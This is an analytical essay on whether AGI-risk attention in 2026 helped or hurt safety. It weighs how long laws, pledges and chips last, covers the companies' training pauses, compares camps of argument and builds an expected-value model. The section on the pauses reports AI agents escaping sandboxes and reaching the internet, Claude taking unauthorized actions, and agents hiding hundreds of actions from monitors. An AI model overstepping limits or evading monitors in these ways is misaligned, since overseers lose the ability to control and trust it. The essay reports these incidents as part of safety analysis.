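| Seoul safety frameworks | May 2024 | Weakened | Most companies published one, but some later softened theirs |

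Five of the 11 government measures are intact, three have been weakened, one has been delayed and two have been repealed. Both repealed measures rested on a president's authority, and a new president dropped each within months of taking office. No legislature has repealed a law on frontier models outright.

The measures, including those since repealed, have lasted a combined 20 years or so. Two repeals in that time is a loss of about 10% a year, or 15% if Colorado's replacement counts as a repeal. These rates are rough, since one more repeal would change them a good deal and several of the laws are too new to have faced a hostile government. If Congress overrides state law, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits could also all be lost at once.

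### Promises that companies took back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into capability levels and set out the safeguards each level needed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, reproduces the replacement text. Anthropic now says it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The condition matters because a company is under the most pressure to cut corners when it has no lead. *Silent Revision* also found that Anthropic had removed a commitment to delete model weights.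 The announcement said that hard unilateral commitments were being dropped, but it didn't mention this one.

Anthropic publicly argued that if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, and a promise to stop matters only when the company has a reason to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

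The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, for a total of nine in less than three years. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies' frameworks had become vaguer or weaker between versions without a clear justification, and contrasted them with Anthropic's long public reasoning. OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

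*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition steadily erodes promises like these, because safety costs money and a rival can save by spending less on it. A law that binds every competitor removes part of that pressure. The companies that made commitments at the White House in 2023 said they would keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025), but Congress never passed any.

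Some promises led to law before companies weakened them. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. None of those laws requires a developer to pause when its safeguards fall behind, so when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, no legal duty took its place.

### How long a chip lasts

Chips account for a large part of companies' AI spending, and people disagree about how quickly they lose value. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. A company that writes it off over four years books $10,000 a year in depreciation, or $5,000 a year if it uses eight years. A company that assumes a longer life therefore reports higher profits from the same chip.

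Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset* reports that the large cloud companies write off servers over five to six years, while some banks and credit investors assume only three to four when they lend against chips. Nvidia, which wants those loans to go ahead, says its best chips can earn money for up to a decade. In January 2025 Meta began depreciating most of its servers over 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). The investor Michael Burry thinks depreciation periods like Meta's are too long, and Rajgopal reports his estimate that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

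The physical evidence favours a longer life for data-centre chips. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after Nvidia launched them, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. The chips still worked. At one American research centre, operators replaced only 0.36% of their A100 chips a year. But a Google architect cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* put the life of a data-centre chip at one to three years.

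Resale prices also support the optimists' view for now. Silicon Data found that used A100 and H100 chips were worth much more than a three- or five-year write-off would imply, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. But a shortage is keeping these prices high, and they would fall if AI companies needed less computing power. Rajgopal adds that an old chip that still works doesn't prove the investment was worthwhile.

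A chip can be rented out for years without helping much to advance the frontier. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, chips that could handle the largest training run of 2026 would supply only a sixty-fourth of the compute for the largest run of 2029. However, a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of how it ranks among other models. In 2029 the same chips could still train a model as capable as the best of 2026, and probably a better one, since researchers keep finding ways to train with less compute.

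### Buildings, people and files

A data centre's shell and power supply last much longer than its first chips. Connecting a large site to the electricity grid can take years, but its owner can then replace the chips several times without waiting again. Old buildings therefore speed up later construction, even if the company that built them goes bankrupt.

Supply chains fall between chips and buildings. A factory that makes advanced memory can run for a decade or more, but its owner will expand it only while orders keep coming. The orders are very large. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Customers can sometimes get out of contracts, as Microsoft did when it gave up leases, but they usually have to pay to do so.

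Companies can redirect staff much faster. By the end of August, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. UA.News reports that dozens of people who had worked on making models more capable later moved to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 others were to follow. These employees could move back just as quickly, and they take their skills with them if they leave for a competitor.

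Published methods and released model weights are permanent, because a developer can't delete the copies on other people's computers. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that downloadable models were about half a year behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, a hacking capability that one company reaches early becomes impossible to withdraw about six months later. The surge may only have brought that date forward, since someone would probably have released similar weights eventually, but defenders can't recover the preparation time they lost as a result.

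### A worked comparison

The following example compares a rule that has an 80% chance of surviving each year, a chip that its owner writes off evenly over five years, and a building that its owner writes off evenly over 25. After *t* years, the chance that the rule survives is 0.8^t, and the share of the purchase price left on the books is 1 − t/5 for the chip and 1 − t/25 for the building.

| Years later | Chance that the rule survives | Chip's remaining book value | Building's remaining book value |
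|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 40% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 0% | 60% |

After the first year, the chip loses its value faster than the rule loses its chance of survival. A $10 billion data centre consisting of $7 billion of chips and $3 billion of buildings and power equipment would keep $2.4 billion, or 24% of its value, after five years, which is less than the rule's 33%. The two would be equal if the chips had a life of about 5.7 years, so the comparison depends on how long chips last, which Burry and the technology companies dispute.

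Rules have also survived more often so far than the 80% rate implies. A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each year has a 59% chance of lasting five years, and the chips would need a life of about ten years to match it. Repealed rules can also return. If the yearly survival rate is 80% but a repealed rule has a 10% chance each year of coming back, the chance that the rule is in force after five years rises from 33% to about 45%.

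These percentages compare a probability with a book value, so they show only how fast each side declines. A surviving rule may no longer fit the technology, and a chip with no book value may still be running.

### The training pauses of 2026

Companies can also give up speed directly, by stopping work. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

| Company and time | What stopped | When it resumed |
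|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it meant to release | After two weeks, though the largest planned run waited longer |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | After several weeks, for the most part |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |
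| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher security standards. OpenAI wrote that meeting those standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

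The 11-day pause in September began when one of OpenAI's research models got limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its finding that they could "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI says it then fixed the flaws. It didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

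Anthropic's pause is the longest of the four and the only one that did not follow an incident. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have held back more than six weeks of ordinary progress, because METR found that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. At that pace, six weeks of work would equal almost 12 weeks without AI's help.

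The pause is only partial, however. UA.News points out that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Anthropic's October share filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* attributes to fears that someone would steal the weights. It is unclear whether that was the same delay.

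Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Global News notes that he had recommended 60 to 90 days. Comparing the two figures gives a fair idea of how much a company will give up while its rivals are free to continue.

These pauses reduce acceleration by roughly a few weeks for each company, but they are not governance gains as defined here, because no outsider could have made either company keep them. They also show that a laboratory can stop its most important work within days and still have customers afterwards, which makes it harder to claim that nobody can slow down. But the chips and contracts stayed in place, so each company could resume whenever it liked.

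### Where the asymmetry holds

A president can cancel an order and a company can rewrite a promise, but nobody can recall a published method or a downloaded model. This asymmetry mostly doesn't hold for laws and chips. On the record so far, a statute has a better than even chance of lasting five years, and a chip will have lost much of its value to frontier research by then. A reasonable guess at that chance is 55% for a statute and 20% for a presidential order or a company promise, though 55% could be far too high for state laws because a single act of Congress could override them.

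Until a dangerous model exists, a delay can cancel earlier acceleration. If the model is on course to arrive six months early, a six-month pause restores its original date. Once the model exists and others have copied its weights, no pause can do this. A legislature can likewise pass a repealed rule again, as long as the rule is in force when the model arrives. But companies can make up for lost time in weeks, while SB 53 took a year to pass after the veto of SB 1047.

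## Who says the surge helped, who says it harmed, and where they part

Two people can agree on how long a law or a chip lasts and still disagree about whether the surge of attention did any good. Most of the published argument comes from five camps:

- Backfire: publicity about AGI fed the race to build it.
- Campaigning: costly rules never pass without publicity, and silence would have left the field to developers.
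- Products: useful chatbots and the hope of profit drove both the spending and the rules, so those who raised the alarm changed little.
- Distraction: talk of AGI suited the industry and drew effort away from present harms.
- Speed: earlier AI is a benefit, so acceleration belongs among the gains.

### Backfire

One writer who wants a pause in AI development still worries about campaigning for one, because some governments would hear only that AI is powerful. Governments can do far more damage than a start-up, so the writer gives such campaigning about even odds of doing more good than harm.

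The history of the leading laboratories gives this fear some support. Shane Legg had given talks about the risks of AGI before he helped found DeepMind. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep AGI safe, and the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic said the same. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had introduced many people to the idea that AI could be dangerous, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman was needling a critic, but he also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, which Altman co-founded.

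Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, goes further in *What just happened?*, arguing that researchers who joined the laboratories to make AI safe did much to make it powerful. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising systems smarter than people, and it became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, which some safety-minded researchers worked on because they thought this would make models more honest.

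Paul Christiano, who worked on the feedback method at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if the company had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's tests, in which people preferred a small model trained with feedback to one with more than 100 times as many parameters. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, doubts that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models, but admits that nobody knows what would have happened. Google had shown a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, months before GPT-3, so at least one other company was close.

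All of this predates the surge. It shows that a warning can inspire a few founders to build what they fear, but not that the later surge led governments to do the same. Ngo's criticism also doesn't fit the backfire camp's argument well, because he doesn't object to publicity. He blames safety researchers for allying themselves with the companies and almost never criticising them in public. He adds that he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world.

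Defenders of the safety movement reply that anyone who blames it for the AI laboratories must also credit it for the field of safety research and for the people who were ready to propose rules when politicians finally asked.

### Campaigning

Before the surge, many people who feared AI opposed any attempt to slow it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gives one reason. A campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those that could be shamed, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and careless rivals would then overtake them.

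Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, answered such arguments in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. Restraint does not always need a treaty, either. Hardly anybody eats sand, because people know it would do them no good, and accurate information about a sufficiently dangerous AI could work the same way.

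Grace answers the fear of losing a race with a series of small games. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, so each does better to build regardless of the other's choice. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everybody loses ten units if either player builds. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit and would do better to hold back. If the other builds, a player expects to lose six units by building too and ten by holding back. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's choice.

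With the same payoffs, if *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, compared with zero when both hold back. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back. Both players therefore always build when *p* is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. If a warning raises their estimate of *p* from 30% to 60%, they can both hold back, provided that each expects the other to. If it convinces them only that AI is powerful, their estimate stays at 30% and both still build.

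Grace says that her numbers are invented. She also cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. With these payoffs, that level of risk would still produce an arms race. But the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI, and a larger loss lowers the level of risk at which the situation stops being an arms race.

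Events have gone against one of her more hopeful guesses, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring a decent slowdown. Several of them signed the extinction statement five months later, but their companies kept scaling for three years. This is a point in favour of public campaigning, because convincing the leaders privately was not enough.

Campaigners have since gathered some evidence that they can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 96% agreed afterward that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was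 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical voters, there was no comparison group, and Soares was promoting his own book.

A broader test by Trippenbach and colleagues, with 1,063 people, found the opposite. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. An evening of argument may persuade people whom a short message doesn't. But if campaigners focus on jobs and children as a result, they may get laws on those subjects, which would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

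### Products

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that alarm about AI did not cause the boom. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the funding. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting progress then frightened people. They add that a warning needn't make AI sound desirable, since someone can warn that a chatbot might help a terrorist make a biological weapon without claiming that it will soon run the world.

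Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper partly clears his own employer of blame. Finding no evidence of an effect is also weaker than finding evidence that there was none. Even so, Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut spending in 2023, when alarm was highest, which supports the argument.

The products camp is less convincing about rules. The popularity of chatbots can explain why legislators wanted an AI law, but not why California's law covers models that escape human control. Someone can accept that products caused most of the investment and still give the people who raised the alarm much of the credit for the frontier laws.

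Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI, so he agrees with Swoboda and colleagues that it brought in the money. Unlike them, he holds the safety researchers who helped build ChatGPT partly responsible.

### Distraction

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to AGI receiving "outsized attention". They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, no present injustice can outweigh it. They regard such probabilities as opinions, even though they look like measurements.

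They also think this way of arguing suits companies. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so a company can fund research on extinction without risking income, while avoiding questions about discrimination or the water its data centres use. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) makes the related charge that those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions.

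Part of the complaint is about money and access. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. The sum is large for a cause that depends on donations, though in 2026 the four biggest builders of data centres spend about that much every four hours. The fellowship is evidence of access, but the Senate's work produced no law on frontier AI.

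This camp and the backfire camp agree on some causes. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race and companies to invest. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar claim about investment and says that poorer countries bear the burden. Neither criticism shows that an investor acted on the warnings.

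The claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read either nothing or five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated various outcomes. The table compares those who read about existential risks with those who read nothing.

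| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

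The significance labels use the researchers' adjusted figures because 69 hypotheses were registered in advance and, without adjustment, some would have looked true by chance. Only the −0.42 in May clearly favours the distraction camp, and that effect disappeared in the larger June experiment. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

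The experiments measured what people said just after reading five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether funders, experts and regulators neglect present harms. Even if readers can worry about two things at once, a minister might still neglect one of them because time for legislation is limited.

Governments' actions give the camp only mixed support. The EU delayed its rules on hiring and policing but not those on frontier models. However, US states had passed dozens of AI laws before any of them regulated frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, which fits badly with the camp's idea that existential risk is a convenient subject for companies.

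### Speed

Supporters of faster AI development want different things from it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The Trump administration puts more weight on economic growth and staying ahead of China. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They complain that the critics have no standard argument to respond to, and the paper's title suggests that no evidence could prove the fears wrong.

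Some people who take the danger seriously have also argued for speed. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, whom Grace quotes, suggested that advanced AI might help against other catastrophes, so getting it sooner would shorten the world's exposure to them. A more common argument concerns "overhang", the chips and money that accumulate while developers hold back. Someone may later use them all at once, and AI would then improve too suddenly for people to react. Spending steadily now would keep progress gradual. Christiano wrote that he would much rather see the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a more expensive run is harder to scale up quickly.

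Ngo replies that people used this argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on. One group sped up the algorithms and another the investment, each assuming that something else would hold progress back later. The supply of chips was the last plausible limit, and he thinks the investment boom has made that limit look doubtful too. Grace was less sure in 2022 and wrote that the considerations could "basically all go either way".

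Much of the dispute about speed depends on values. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would prevent six million deaths, a tenth of the roughly 60 million that occur each year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. For someone who counts only people alive today, the earlier date is worth having if it adds less than 0.075 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Someone who also counts future generations would accept only a much smaller increase.

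### People who changed their minds

Ngo's view has changed most clearly. While writing his essay, he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against the post. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. In August 2026 he wrote that the movement to pause or stop AI now excites him more than the rest of the field does, though he doubts that it thinks clearly enough about politics. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* reads his essay as accusing the community of potentially fatal mistakes that it could still correct.

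Yudkowsky changed his strategy earlier. In April 2022 he wrote that AI risk "isn't primarily a social-political problem", because if the careful laboratories stopped, a careless one would destroy the world about a year later. By March 2023 he was asking *Time* readers to support shutting down advanced AI development everywhere. He had gone from doubting that persuasion would help to addressing the public, though he could say the two positions are consistent, since a worldwide ban would also stop the careless laboratory. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded and where Soares works, announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research.

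Amodei pushed for larger models at OpenAI and in 2026 asked the whole industry to pace itself, though his company still builds larger models. henryaj reports that the journalist Dylan Matthews heard the case for AI risk at a conference in 2015, dismissed it partly because it sounded weird, and has since written that he was wrong. Matthews changed his mind about the danger, but that doesn't show whether publicizing it helped.

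It is harder to find prominent people who moved the other way, from campaigning to regretting it. This may not mean much, because someone who decides that publicity was a mistake has an obvious reason not to say so publicly.

### Where each pair parts

| Pair | Point on which they part | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire and campaigning | What the rules are worth and how long they last | Evidence, though much of it will come late |
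| Backfire and products | What caused the investment | Evidence |
| Backfire and distraction | What rules on future dangers are worth | Evidence about the danger, then values |
| Backfire and speed | Whether earlier AI is worse | Both |
| Campaigning and products | Whether frontier rules would have come anyway | Evidence |
| Campaigning and distraction | What frontier rules are worth beside rules on present harms | Mostly values |
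| Campaigning and speed | Whether earlier AI is worse | Both |
| Products and distraction | Whether talk of AGI brought companies money | Evidence |
| Products and speed | Whether alarm can slow AI at all | Evidence |
| Distraction and speed | Whether earlier AI is worse for the people it harms now | Both |

The most direct evidence is about what caused the investment, and it favours the products camp without proving it entirely right. There is also evidence about how long rules last, but the record is still short.

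How much the rules are worth is a factual question that nobody can answer yet. A law that makes a developer publish its tests might prevent a disaster or might have no effect, and it may not be clear which until a really dangerous model exists. Until then, people judge the rules by their own estimates of the danger, which is why the backfire and campaigning camps can value the same law so differently.

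Deciding whether earlier AI is worse requires both a forecast and a moral choice. The forecast is how much risk a year of acceleration adds, which is a question of fact even if it is hard to measure. The moral choice is how to weigh a patient who dies waiting for a cure against people not yet born, and a citizen's right to fair treatment today against a small chance of losing everything.

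## Adding up the account

Comparing a law with six months of acceleration requires a common unit. The most useful one is the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. A law that lowers this probability from 20% to 19% is worth one percentage point. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord equates a 1% chance of extinction with roughly 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

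In this unit, the surge's effect is:

net benefit = Σ(a × d × r) − s × m × h

The Σ means adding up the results for every governance gain. The letters stand for:

- *a*, the attributable share of a gain. Tests of timing, tracing and comparison supply the value, such as the 0.8 suggested for SB 53.
- *d*, durability, here the chance that the gain still works when the first really dangerous model arrives. The record so far suggested 0.55 over five years for a statute and 0.2 for a presidential order.
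- *r*, the risk reduced, or how many points the gain would take off the probability of catastrophe if it were in full force at that moment. Nobody has measured this, so it has to come from judgement.
- *s*, the attributable share of the acceleration.
- *m*, the months by which a level of capability arrives early, which one can estimate from compute.
- *h*, the risk added per month, or how many points the probability of catastrophe rises when dangerous capability arrives a month sooner. Published models help here, but they disagree widely.

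The terms for each gain should be multiplied before the gains are added together. Suppose one law would cut the risk by 1.8 points but has only a 20% chance of surviving, because companies hate it, while another would cut it by 0.2 points and has an 80% chance. Together they are worth an expected 0.52 points. Using the average value and average durability for both laws would give 1.0, almost twice as much.

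Ryan Greenblatt's first estimates, which put the risk of an AI takeover 38 percentage points lower under a strong international agreement, suggest rough values for *r* and *h*. On those estimates, a law that raised the chance of such an agreement by 2.6 percentage points would reduce the risk by about one point. A lost month that lowered the chance by a quarter of a percentage point would increase the risk by about 0.1 points. Greenblatt later came to think the gap is smaller, which would reduce both values.

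### From compute to months

Suppose compute would have grown by a factor *k* a year without the surge, and instead grew by *K* a year for *T* years. It ends at K^T times its starting level. On the slower path, compute reaches the same level after *t* years, when k^t = K^T, so t = T ln K / ln k. The time gained is therefore:

T(ln K / ln k − 1)

With k = 4, K = 5 and T = 3.5, compute grows about 280-fold instead of 128-fold. The slower path would need 4.06 years to reach 280, so the gain is about 6.8 months. Each further year at the faster rate adds another 1.9 months.

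The result depends heavily on the baseline. If compute would otherwise have tripled each year, the same actual growth represents a gain of 19.5 months. If it would have grown fivefold anyway, the gain is zero. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. The surge could have made no difference, or it could have prevented a slowdown. The data also end in 2025, the first year the largest companies' capital spending exceeded its old trend.

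AI capability depends on algorithms as well as compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that testing new algorithms takes compute, so slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. They measure capability by "time horizon", the time a human would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The formula then gives 6.8 months for capability, the same as for compute, because the constant that links them cancels out.

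They checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ mainly in size. The same relationship between compute and time horizon fit both families well, though it flattened somewhat among the largest models, and they don't consider the result decisive.

The gain is smaller if algorithms would have improved just as fast with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms are worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. Effective compute would then grow 17.5-fold a year with the surge and 14-fold without it, which shortens the gain to about 3.6 months. Their model also assumes there is no runaway in which AI systems keep improving AI software without more chips. That assumption looks less safe now that METR has found that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast.

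A lasting change in the growth rate affects distant milestones far more than a one-time change does. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI that can do a month's work would arrive 4.8 years later if the time horizon took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if the time horizon were halved once.

If compute normally grows by a factor of *k* each year, a single jump by a factor of *F* gains ln *F* / ln *k* years. The four largest builders of data centres plan to spend about 1.7 times as much in 2026 as their old trend implied. If the largest training runs grow in the same proportion, and compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the jump gains nearly five months. The central guess was that AGI-stakes attention explains 15% of the extra spending. Removing that share would set training back by about two and a half weeks, or six weeks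 at the high guess of 35%. These figures leave out Stargate and xAI, and they would be too high if most of the extra chips run existing models.

In early 2023, people made a similar calculation in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post about training models on human feedback. One commenter guessed that a lasting rise of 2–5% in AI investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The formula for a single jump gives a similar 5 to 13 days. The same commenter thought releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Another replied that the money ChatGPT attracted might speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as ordinary AI investment, since more of it was aimed directly at AGI.

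### What a month of delay is worth

Experts disagree about the total risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. But an extra month may be worth little on either view, because its value depends on how fast the risk falls while people wait. Waiting hardly helps if catastrophe is almost certain whatever people do, and it is unnecessary if there is no danger.

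If the risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, or about 0.17 points a month. If the risk starts at 5%, a month of delay removes only about 0.04 points.

Waiting also has dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. War or a stock of unused chips could also make AI more dangerous in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a model by Binder in which people should keep waiting until the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, the AI risk in the model's example would first have to fall from 20% to about 1%,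 which would take roughly three decades.

Bostrom's own answer is very different, because he counts only people alive today, who are going to die anyway. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence cures ageing. On those figures, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

His assumptions also change the answer in the example. Waiting a year lowers the risk of a fatal launch from 20% to 18%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people die who would have lived without the delay. For people alive today, this roughly cancels the benefit of waiting, but the delay is still well worth it for someone whose only concern is human survival.

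Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He also has his own life in mind, since he is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that, even from humanity's point of view, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. It adds that selfish actors should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always help. A technique that makes AI somewhat safer could persuade a reckless developer to launch. This is a reason to be careful with *r* as well as *h*.

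Some estimates of the value of delay can't be used for *h*. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* arrives at about half a billion dollars a day. It uses figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell to infer that a donor can extend someone's life by a day for about 50 cents. A 10% chance of extinction among 10 billion people then makes each day of delay worth a billion days of life. This is the value of people dying later, which would be the same even if waiting made AI no safer.

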